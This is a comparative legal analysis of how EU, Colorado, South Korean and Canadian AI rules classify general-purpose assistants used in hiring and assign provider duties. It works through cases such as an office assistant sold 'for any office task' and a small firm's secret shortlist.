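BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) sets out this objection. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, is a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, so its members have an interest in the outcome. It asked the Commission to revise paragraphs 11 and 12, along with a paragraph that limits the Article 6(3) filter, because it says they "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It did not ask the Commission to delete the sentence about foreseeable uses.

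Providers often use contracts and product documents to limit how customers may use a product. BSA thinks these limits should affect the product's classification, and it wants examples of limits that are consistent enough to do so. It also says that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do with a general-purpose system, and that a customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. On this view, a general-purpose system cannot meet the test for high-risk classification when it first goes on sale.

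The claim about eliminating a category goes too far, because paragraph 12 does not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk if their providers consistently exclude high-risk uses. But BSA has a reasonable point about the structure of the Act. Article 25(1)(c) deals with customers who change the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that was not previously high-risk, so legislators must have expected that some general-purpose systems would not be high-risk at first. If almost no provider can write an exclusion that satisfies the Commission, that provision will rarely apply.

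The request to consider usage policies is weaker, since paragraph 12 already lists them among the documents an authority should read. The disagreement is over how much they should count. BSA proposes that a system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as a general-purpose product that was "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk uses. This condition is much easier to meet than an exclusion, because a company can truthfully say it did not design its assistant specifically for hiring and still welcome sales to recruiters.

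The argument about control is also limited, because paragraph 12 requires a provider to be consistent about what it is selling, which it can control, and does not require it to watch its customers. The argument is stronger against the election chapter, where a provider may have to predict which questions will elicit political advice and make the chatbot refuse to answer them.

Treating a general assistant as high-risk is also difficult in practice. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess risks, check data and write instructions for an intended purpose. For a hiring tool, they would consider particular jobs, applicants and employers. A general assistant might also be able to mark school essays and judge whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Its provider would have to do comparable work for each of these uses or exclude them, although many customers will use the assistant only to summarise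 meetings.

For the product route, BSA similarly asked that a statement in a contract or product document be enough to show that a provider does not intend a general-purpose system to serve as a safety component. Such a statement would not help where a component qualifies because its failure would endanger people, since a disclaimer does not reduce that danger.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, also asked the European Commission to revise its draft guidance. CDT Europe wanted clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several examples could lead authorities to apply the Act inconsistently, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

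EPD had previously argued that the requirement of intention made it very difficult to bring any system within the election entry. It welcomed the draft because the scope was much broader than it had expected, but complained that the point about general-purpose chatbots was hard to find in the text. It asked the Commission to strengthen this point and to state explicitly when these chatbots are high-risk and which safeguards keep them out of that category. It cited growing evidence that people use chatbots in electoral contexts and that chatbots can influence how people vote.

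Two of EPD's other proposals would widen the entry further. It wants the Commission to list recommender systems that companies have tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. It also wants to cover software that analyses voter data if the results feed directly into attempts to influence voters. The draft excludes analysis by sociological agencies if its only function is to inform. EPD objects that a campaign can use the same analysis to decide whom to target, so the classification should depend on where the results go. This would make the election entry depend somewhat more on a system's actual use and less on its stated purpose.

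BSA and EPD disagree about how many chatbots should be high-risk, but both want the Commission to say what a provider must do to keep a chatbot out of that category. The draft gives its clearest examples for elections, so a provider that wants to exclude uses such as hiring or credit scoring has to work out for itself how far the same approach applies.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. EPD expected them by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November, but Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no decision on the guidelines. Paragraph 12 is therefore still a proposal, and the Commission may change it before the high-risk duties begin in December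 2027.

### The tests in Canada, Colorado and South Korea

Canada's 2023 amendments to AIDA came closest to the EU's approach because their test also concerned intended uses. Under the words "at least one" in the bill itself, a system with many purposes met the test if only one of them was listed. The test also depended on what one could reasonably conclude about those uses, so a company would have had difficulty relying on an implausible disclaimer.

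The Canadian wording did not say whose intention counted or which documents would prove it, so regulators or courts would have had to decide whether "any office task" included hiring. Their answer would have mattered less than in the EU, however, because the government proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems. Those duties would have applied to the provider of an office assistant even if none of the assistant's intended uses was listed.

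Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a system was high-risk if, "when deployed", it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one, whatever purpose its developer intended. An assistant sold for drafting letters would have become high-risk if an employer used it to rank job applicants and the ranking was a substantial factor in choosing whom to interview. In the EU, the same use would at first be misuse of a system that was not high-risk.

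The 2024 Act's exclusion for chatbots depended partly on an "accepted use policy" against discriminatory or harmful content, such as hateful messages. Unlike the exclusions in paragraph 12, this policy did not have to forbid using the chatbot for lending or for hiring tasks such as ranking applicants.

But the exclusion gave developers less protection than it seemed to, because it did not apply if the chatbot made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. However good its policy, a chatbot could still be high-risk because of how a customer used it. A chatbot that played no such part was already outside the general definition, so the exclusion mainly reassured companies that selling an ordinary chatbot would not by itself bring them under the Act.

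Colorado's 2026 statute, Senate Bill 26-189, applies different tests to customers and developers. A customer's duties depend on how it actually uses a tool, regardless of how the tool was advertised. A developer's duties depend on the uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool, so the developer test resembles the EU's purpose test. The word "configured" may cover more than marketing, since a developer could set up an assistant to screen applicants for one customer without advertising that service.

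South Korea's definition also depends on how a system is used rather than on its declared purpose, but Article 33 of the AI Basic Act requires companies that provide AI, or products and services that use it, to review in advance whether the AI is high-impact. A company that is unsure may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is, and the minister may consult an expert committee. Because asking is optional, companies will in most cases proceed on the basis of their own review.

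A formal confirmation is useful when a listed area is as broad as "judgments or evaluations" that significantly affect someone's rights. In the EU, the European Commission suggests that providers in doubt ask its AI Act Service Desk or the national authorities, but providers remain responsible for classification. Even a company that seeks formal confirmation for an office assistant can describe only the uses it expects, and the ministry cannot assess a use that neither of them has thought of.

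### An assistant "for any office task"

A hypothetical company sells an office assistant under the slogan "for any office task". The assistant can read job applications and compare them with a job description. The company is considering three approaches to hiring.

The company's simplest option is to say nothing about hiring. Its terms of service forbid illegal and hateful content, and its marketing shows people writing emails and summarising meetings. Under the Commission's draft, the assistant would be high-risk from the day it went on sale, because the slogan advertises it for a broad range of work, nothing excludes hiring, and the company can foresee that some customers will use it to sort applicants.

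Alternatively, the company could forbid customers to use the assistant for employment decisions, but keep an advertisement in which a manager turns sixty applications into a shortlist of five. The assistant would still be high-risk in the EU, because the advertisement promotes the forbidden use. In Canada, it would also have been reasonable to conclude that hiring was an intended use. Under Colorado's 2026 statute, the advertisement would be evidence that the developer had marketed the assistant for hiring.

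The most restrictive approach is for the company to exclude employment decisions in its terms, instructions and sales materials, and make the assistant decline to rank applicants. The company would probably have to drop its slogan too, since choosing whom to interview is an office task. "For writing, summarising and scheduling" might be more accurate. If the company also consistently excluded all the other listed uses that the assistant could perform, such as marking students' work or scoring a person's credit, the assistant would not be high-risk when it went on sale.

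| Law | No mention of hiring | Terms forbid it, advertisement promotes it | Consistent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the draft guidelines | High-risk at release | High-risk at release | Not high-risk at release |
| Canada, 2023 draft | Probably high-impact | High-impact | Probably not high-impact, but general-purpose duties apply |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | High-risk if it is a substantial factor in a hiring decision | Same | Same, if a customer gets round the exclusion |
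| Colorado, 2026 statute | Customer has duties if it materially influences a hiring decision; developer's position is unclear | Customer has the same duties; developer must provide documentation | Customer has the same duties; developer probably has none for this use |
| South Korea | Depends on use; under the ministry's guideline, hiring counts only if fully automated | Same | Same |

The marketing changes the result most in the EU and Canada. In Colorado, it affects the developer's duties under the 2026 statute but not the customer's. In South Korea, it matters mainly as evidence of the uses a company should consider in its review. An employer that ignores a genuine exclusion would therefore be covered immediately in Colorado, while in the EU an authority would have to ask whether the employer had changed the assistant's purpose.

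The policies of large AI companies do not fit neatly into any of the three columns. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas included employment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration, which are also fields in Annex III. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy treated résumé screening and other hiring tools as high-risk uses and required a qualified professional to review the results. Both companies set conditions for using AI in hiring but did not rule it out.

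Such conditions would not keep an assistant out of the EU's high-risk category under the draft, though they may well prevent harm. The Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so a policy that allows customers to rank applicants with human review still allows a listed use. If the provider also presents the assistant as suitable for almost any work, the result is the same as in the first column. If the Commission adopted paragraph 12 unchanged and authorities followed it, many general assistants would be high-risk from 2 December 2027 unless their providers rewrote both their policies and their marketing.

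## How much influence on a decision is required

A system with a listed use may still be exempt from the stricter duties if it contributes too little to the decision. Few people would want to regulate a program that renames CV files so that recruiters can find them as strictly as one that recommends whom to interview. The EU distinguishes such systems by the task the provider intends them to perform, Colorado by the effect of their output on the decision, and South Korea's ministry largely by whether a person takes part. Canada's drafts made no such distinction.

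### The EU's four conditions

A system must meet at least one of four conditions to pass the Article 6(3) filter. The filter applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover safety components that are high-risk under Annex I. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as changing the format of data or filing documents into fixed categories. The Commission gives the example of a system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for. It takes the grade from the form and does not assess the child. If it also scored the applications, or marked some as "useful" and others as "less useful", it would no longer qualify.

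A system may also improve the result of work that a person has already finished. For instance, it can flag contradictions in a completed report, but it cannot propose a substantially different conclusion. The improvement must not change the rights or economic position of anyone affected, so a recruiter could use such a system to polish a rejection letter but not to reconsider the rejection.

The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A benefits office could run one on completed eligibility checks to find cases that officials decided differently from similar ones. This condition allows the system more influence than the others do, because an official may change a decision after seeing the discrepancy. But the official must first review the case properly, including the evidence behind the original assessment, and the system must not propose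 outcomes itself.

Finally, a system may perform a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment begins. In the Commission's example, a system gives a benefits official general information, namely the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance. A system that evaluates the applicant or recommends an outcome is not preparatory, even if the official makes the decision afterwards.

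The Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the filter's four conditions, so a provider cannot rely on other arguments, such as evidence that its system rarely harms anyone. But the Commission also says authorities must read the conditions in light of the filter's general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A ranking tool therefore cannot qualify by showing that recruiters mostly ignore it, but a system whose task looks procedural may fail to qualify if it shapes the result.

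Providers apply the filter themselves. They must document their reasoning before release and register the exempted system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A company cannot split a hiring tool into small modules and exempt each one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, because the Commission treats the modules as one system. It takes the same view of agents.

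### Profiling

A system that meets one of the four conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability, performance at work or likely behaviour. AI systems are always automated, so the provider only has to work out whether the system uses personal data to evaluate someone.

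A system profiles people only if it predicts, assesses or judges something about them. Simply grouping them by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Customs software that assesses shipments from container numbers, routes and descriptions of goods does not profile anyone, because it evaluates the shipment.

The profiling exception can apply even when the system does not evaluate the person the decision is about. The Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling.

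Because of the exception, the filter covers very few uses of AI in hiring, and most of those are clerical. Employers want to know how well an applicant would do the job, and almost any output that helps them judge this evaluates a personal aspect of the applicant.

### A human signature

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the Commission's draft, a tool can be regulated even if a person makes the final decision, though many companies assume otherwise. A person's involvement counts only at the filter stage, as evidence that the system's own task is minor. A provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

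Whether a system is high-risk depends on how the system and the person divide the work. A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if its instructions require a qualified recruiter to approve every rejection, because the tool evaluates the applicants before the recruiter does. A program that copies job titles from CVs into a table may be exempt, because it leaves all evaluation to the recruiter.

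This strictness has a good reason. Otherwise, a provider could leave the category, and so avoid the Act's own oversight requirement, by promising oversight without having to show that it worked. The drawback is that the Act treats careful and careless employers alike, since a ranking tool is high-risk whether recruiters read every application in full or approve the list unread.

### Colorado's two tests

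Colorado's 2024 Act covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". The definition expressly included content about a consumer used as a basis for the decision. The Act excluded narrow procedural tasks and the detection of deviations from earlier decisions, in wording close to two of the EU's conditions.

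Colorado's 2026 statute, Senate Bill 26-189, instead uses the test of whether a tool's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must meet two conditions. It must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", where "de minimis" means too small to matter legally. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

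Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which analyzes an earlier proposal with the same test, calls this a higher bar than "substantial factor". That seems right, mainly because of the second condition. Under the 2024 Act, it was enough that a score helped a recruiter to decide and could have changed the result. The new statute requires that the score actually affected the result, which is harder to establish because nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done without it.

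The statute allows the attorney general to clarify the test with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Standard 2 is much more favorable to employers. It treats any output that is "not a substantial factor" as de minimis, and an output may qualify if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

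The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes the example of an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as each interviewer's score. Suppose there are four interviewers, so the automated score is a fifth of the total. They give Ana an average of 80 and Ben an average of 78, while the system gives Ana 60 and Ben 75. Ben gets the job with 77.4 to Ana's 76, although Ana would have got it on the interviewers' scores alone.

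The system's score made up a fifth of the total, which is more than trivial, and it changed the result, so the system materially influenced the decision under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews carried four times as much weight. But that standard also depends on whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and the interviewers preferred the candidate who lost. Consistency is the better guide here because the weights alone don't show that the system determined who was hired.

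Both versions help the attorney general by presuming that an output, such as a score or recommendation about a person, influenced the decision if the outcome was consistent with it and the decision-maker either reviewed it or used it to screen what they saw. Under Standard 2, an employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the outcome. The decision-maker must also have had the authority to decide and known enough about the subject to understand that information.

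*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the department adopted Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October and kept the presumption. Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, which supported Standard 2 but wanted the department to drop the condition about consistent outcomes. The Chamber argued that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool, so the presumption treats correlation as causation and penalises accurate tools. It also said that the presumption would give employers less reason to pay for human review.

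The point about accuracy is fair, since a good tool and a good recruiter will often agree. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer, unlike the rejected applicant, knows how its recruiter worked. Employers also still have a reason to review applications carefully, because that is how they rebut the presumption.

A more serious weakness is that the presumption misses some real influence. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting an applicant, and this makes the manager wary enough to hire the applicant at a lower salary. The presumption does not arise because the outcome differs from the recommendation, even though the tool probably cost the applicant money. The attorney general would have to prove the influence without the presumption.

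The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer group, also asked for stronger rules, together with two other groups, and testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but makes a rule on material influence optional.

Whichever version prevails, an employer must tell applicants about a covered tool before using it, when the employer cannot yet know whether the output will affect anyone's result. This is manageable because the statute accepts a prominent public notice. Explaining an adverse decision is harder, because the employer must establish what the tool did in each case.

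California's rules, which also start to apply on 1 January 2027, give human involvement far more weight. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a company if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's Standard 2 uses similar factors, but only as evidence of how much the output mattered.

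### South Korea and Canada

Under the South Korean ministry's final guideline, human involvement can keep a hiring or health system out of the high-impact category, but a system for certain kinds of loan review qualifies if AI has a significant effect on the decision. This helps explain why the ministry thought so few current systems qualified.

In South Korea, a tool that ranks job candidates is not high-impact if a recruiter makes the final decision, whereas in the EU the recruiter's role does not change the tool's status. The odd result is that South Korea's duty of human oversight applies in hiring only where no person was taking part in the decisions. The duty may bring people into fully automated hiring, but it does not cover a recruiter who approves two hundred rejections in ten minutes, unless the ministry regards that process as fully automated too.

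Canada's AIDA drafts had no comparable filter. A system was high-impact if its intended use fell in one of the seven classes, however little its output affected the decision, and only the duties varied with the risk. The practical difference from the EU might have been small, because a program that copied data from CVs could have been high-impact in Canada with very little mitigation required, while in the EU its provider would have to document and register the exemption.

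### Four tasks in hiring

Suppose a company sells a language model for recruitment as four products. One extracts data from CVs, another summarises them, a third ranks the applicants and the fourth rejects some. A recruiter approves each result.

| Task | EU, draft guidelines | Colorado, 2024 Act | Colorado, 2026 statute and draft rules | South Korea, guideline | Canada, 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
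| Extracts data | Probably exempt | Probably not high-risk | Not covered | Not high-impact | Probably high-impact, with light duties |
| Summarises | Exempt only if it does not evaluate the applicant or steer the decision | High-risk if the summary is a basis for the decision | Covered only if it contains an inference that influences the outcome | Not high-impact | Probably high-impact |
| Ranks | High-risk | High-risk | Covered, unless the employer shows that other information decided the matter | Not high-impact | High-impact |
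| Rejects | High-risk | High-risk | Covered, unless the recruiter really reconsiders each case | Not high-impact if the recruiter really decides | High-impact |

Extraction is the easiest task to exempt in the EU because the Act's recitals list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if the program also works out how "senior" each applicant is, it is evaluating them, and the profiling exception applies.

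Summaries are the hardest to classify. A program that lists every job and qualification in the same order for each applicant might pass the EU filter, but one that describes somebody as "a junior candidate with patchy experience" would not, because it evaluates the person. Many summaries fall between these two. They contain no opinion, but the model selects which facts to keep, and the Commission does not accept sorting material by usefulness as a narrow procedural task.

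Colorado's 2026 statute exempts summaries more readily. It excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information", but the provision also mentions "human review of administrative processing", which may not describe choosing an employee. Another provision excludes summaries for human review more generally, unless the system produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The August draft defines "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion, which would include describing a candidate as having "patchy experience" but not simply listing their jobs.

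When a tool ranks applicants, the result under Colorado's law may differ from one applicant to the next. If two hundred people apply and the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs, the employer may be able to show that careful reading and interviews decided among those ten. It can't show this for the other 190, whom the tool affected most, because nobody read their applications. This is true even if the recruiter signed off on all two hundred results.

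The same problem is more serious when the model rejects people directly. A recruiter who clicks "approve" has the authority to change the result but has not reviewed anything independently, so under Standard 2 the approval alone would not rebut the presumption. In South Korea, that approval might be enough to keep the tool out of the high-impact category.

### One product for all four tasks

In practice, a company is more likely to sell one assistant that can do all four. A recruiter can ask it to put sixty CVs into a table, then to summarise the best-qualified applicants, and then to say which five deserve an interview. Within a few minutes, the recruiter has used the same product for both clerical work and ranking.

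The EU filter suits such an assistant badly because it depends on which task the provider intends the system to perform. It was made for products with one modest function, whereas a general assistant's main selling point is its many functions. A provider that offers the assistant for recruitment in general cannot truthfully claim to intend only data extraction. It would have to limit the assistant to minor tasks, in its documents and probably in its design as well, or exclude hiring altogether.

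Colorado's test depends on what a particular output did, so it can treat each use separately. The statute may cover the list of five but not the table of CV data. This is more precise, but it makes the employer responsible for noticing when a conversation moves into a use the statute covers, and an employer that does not keep its recruiters' prompts may be unable to tell.

The 2026 statute also excludes some chatbots that communicate with consumers. The exclusion applies only if nobody marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision and its acceptable use policy prohibits such use. This policy requirement is stricter than the one in the 2024 Act. The exclusion probably would not protect an employer that ignored the policy and used the chatbot for hiring, because the wording covers what any "person", including the employer, intends.

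Neither approach deals well with a summary that steers a decision without recommending anything. Two applicants might have nearly identical careers, but the assistant begins one summary with a professional certificate and the other with an eighteen-month gap in employment. Both summaries are accurate, and neither contains a score or an opinion, but the recruiter may well invite only the first applicant. Colorado's exclusion for summaries would probably apply, since a choice of facts is hard to describe as an "inference". The EU's standard suits this case better because, under the recitals, it depends on whether a system affects the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome. But the provider has to judge this before release, without having seen either summary.

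## Who is responsible when a general system is put to a listed use

Even if the maker of an office assistant consistently rules out its use in hiring, a customer may still let it choose whom to interview. In that case, nobody has checked the assistant against the requirements for recruitment software. The EU addresses this by treating the customer as the provider.

### Three ways to become a provider

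Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the role of provider can pass to a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party, who then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

Rebranding is the simplest way for a company to become the provider of a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency puts its own name on a high-risk ranking tool that is already on the market, the agency becomes the provider, although the agency and the original provider may divide the duties differently by contract.

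A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Unless the original conformity assessment anticipated these changes, the retailer has probably become the provider of a new system. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

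Neither rule applies to a general assistant that was never high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) therefore covers anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. No technical change is necessary. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects its software to a general chatbot and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt. The chatbot returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not changed the model, but it has built a recruiting tool and is the provider of that tool.

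That case is easy because the company made a product with a purpose of its own. It is harder to say how an ordinary user modifies an intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose by the original provider's documents, which a user cannot change by typing into a chat window. But Article 25(1)(c) expressly includes deployers, and it would hardly ever apply to them if only those documents counted. A deployer must therefore be able to give a system a new purpose by the way it uses that system, though the Act does not specify how much use that takes.

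### What the original provider must hand over

When the provider role passes to another party, the company that first sold the system stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of every other copy. Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help needed, particularly for the conformity assessment.

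The 2024 text was vague about what this help must include, and the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation of July, made it more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. A company that has turned a general assistant into a recruiting tool could therefore ask whether the provider knows of errors with foreign qualifications, and ask to run test CVs that differ only in the applicants' names.

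The original provider does not have to give this help if it "has clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that it is still unclear what form this restriction must take and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

The exemption is also carelessly drafted. It removes the whole of paragraph 2, including the sentence under which the original provider stops being a provider. Read literally, a company that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider of the changed system, while a company that allowed them would not. The rest of the exemption mentions only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, so legislators almost certainly meant to lift only that duty.

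Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of the systems, tools or components it uses to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models. Paragraph 4 now expressly mentions AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but makers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

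Paragraph 4 does not exempt a supplier that forbade high-risk uses. Schnurr noticed this gap before the EU adopted the final text, which did not close it. A company with no duty to help under paragraph 2 may therefore still have one under paragraph 4 if its system becomes a component of someone else's high-risk product.

Cooperation also depends on the companies knowing about each other. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider that sells access to many businesses can rarely see what each does with it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers. They also argue that duties that rely on disclosure by providers do not adequately address this division of responsibility among many parties.

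In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promises separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, the Commission's AI Office was to develop several sets of guidelines in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published either of the two promised sets by early December 2026, so companies have no official guidance on how to apply the amended Article 25.

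### A hidden shortlist

Suppose a furniture company with twelve employees subscribes to a general office assistant. Sixty people apply for a job in its warehouse. Marta, the office manager, uploads their CVs, asks the assistant for the best five, and gives the list to the owner as her own work. The owner interviews all five and hires one.

Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the Article 6(3) filter does not exempt the assistant because it evaluated people. If the high-risk duties already applied, either the assistant's maker or the furniture company might have to meet the provider's requirements.

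The argument that the duties fall on the maker is strongest if it sold the assistant "for any office task". Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant sold that way is high-risk from the day of its release. Marta used it as advertised, so she did not change its purpose, and the furniture company is only a deployer. The maker could not pass on the duties by replying that it never classified the assistant as high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) does cover a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", but only if the customer has also modified its purpose.

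There is a practical argument for the same result. The maker knows how it trained the assistant or can ask its model supplier, can test the assistant on thousands of CVs, and can make it refuse to rank applicants. If the maker does this work once, its customers don't each have to attempt it.

The argument that the duties pass to the employer is strongest if the maker consistently excluded hiring, because the listed use then came entirely from the customer. The furniture company chose to recruit, benefited from the shortlist and had authority over Marta, while the maker may never learn what happened. If the duties could not pass to the customer then, a business could avoid the high-risk rules by buying a general assistant and ignoring the maker's instructions.

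The company is probably still the deployer despite Marta's secrecy, because she used the assistant at work, on the company's subscription, to do the company's business. But Article 25(1)(c) requires a change of purpose, and using the assistant does not by itself change its purpose.

Schnurr describes a milder case where a company gives all its staff a general assistant. The HR department still ranks candidates by hand, but some employees use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The same problem arises at a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions but mark the exams themselves. A low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, which Schnurr thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. Schnurr asks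 for guidance on listed uses that arise from employees' everyday work without any decision by their employer.

Marta went further than the employees in Schnurr's case because she asked for a shortlist, but one secret request is better described as misuse than as a new purpose. If the owner had told her to make shortlists this way, or had knowingly let her continue, the company would have given the assistant a recruitment purpose. This reading keeps Article 25(1)(c) from applying to every careless prompt, but it gives employers a reason not to find out how their staff use the assistant.

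A test based on what the company should have known would reduce that problem. Regulators could build on Article 4 of the Act, which, as amended in 2026, requires every deployer to take measures to support its employees' AI literacy, though it does not demand any particular level. A company that gave its staff an assistant and never mentioned hiring would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen them using it to shortlist candidates.

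If the maker excluded hiring and the company neither knew nor should have known about the shortlist, there may be no provider of a high-risk system. The 55 applicants the assistant left out would then have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

### What a small employer could not supply

If the owner had approved Marta's method, the furniture company would have become the provider. It could then describe how it uses the assistant and appoint someone to review the results, but it could not describe the training data, check that data for bias or explain how the model works. It also could not redesign the assistant's logging or stop the maker from replacing the underlying model a week after the company finished its assessment.

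The company also could not learn much from its own results. If six of the sixty applicants are over 55 and none of them makes the shortlist of five, that is only weak evidence of age discrimination, because a random draw would also leave out all six about 58% of the time. The maker could repeat the test with thousands of CVs, but the company may not receive another sixty applications for a year.

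The timing is also a problem, because a provider must complete the conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system into service. The furniture company became a provider by using the assistant for hiring, so it would have been in breach as soon as it became one.

The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, which the Commission must create, and a simplified quality management system. The simplified form does not help a company that lacks the information needed to complete it.

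Article 25(2) could require the maker to supply those facts, but not if the maker clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A clear and consistent exclusion also keeps a general assistant out of the high-risk category at release. The employer is therefore most likely to become the provider in cases where the maker does not have to help it.

Article 25(4) might not fill the gap. It fits a supplier whose product is one part of a high-risk system, but here the assistant is the whole system. Even if it applied, a company with twelve employees would have little chance of negotiating a special agreement with a large software supplier.

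A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that a maker that has excluded hiring in good faith should not have to do free compliance work for customers who ignore the exclusion, and that an employer that wants a ranking tool can buy one made for the purpose. The sensible course for the furniture company is to stop using the assistant for shortlists. This rule is workable for employers who know about it, but it comes too late for people the assistant has already ranked.

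### When an updated system becomes a new one

Even a purpose-built hiring tool may change so much that its original conformity assessment no longer describes it. The EU AI Act treats a system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed.

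Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr adds that when a modification does require a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a company reuse tests and documents for aspects that the modification has not affected.

The same question matters for the exemption of systems already on the market. That exemption ends when a system undergoes a "significant change", which under the Act's recitals is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

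Schnurr lists four ordinary changes to the retailer's hiring tool but does not decide whether each is substantial. That depends mostly on what the original assessment covered.

| Change | Made by | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all jobs, not only entry-level ones | Retailer | Whether the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level jobs |
| Retraining it on the past twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the assessment planned for retraining, and how results shift between groups |
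| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Whether the assessment covered that range of settings |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Whether the assessment anticipated a replacement and set limits on performance |

In the retailer's case, the vendor had assessed the tool only for entry-level shop jobs, so using it to choose managers looks like a change of purpose. The other three are less clear. A vendor can avoid many later assessments by defining the first one broadly, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. Some planning of this kind is sensible, but a plan that let the vendor replace the model without limits on how the new one performs would make the definition almost useless.

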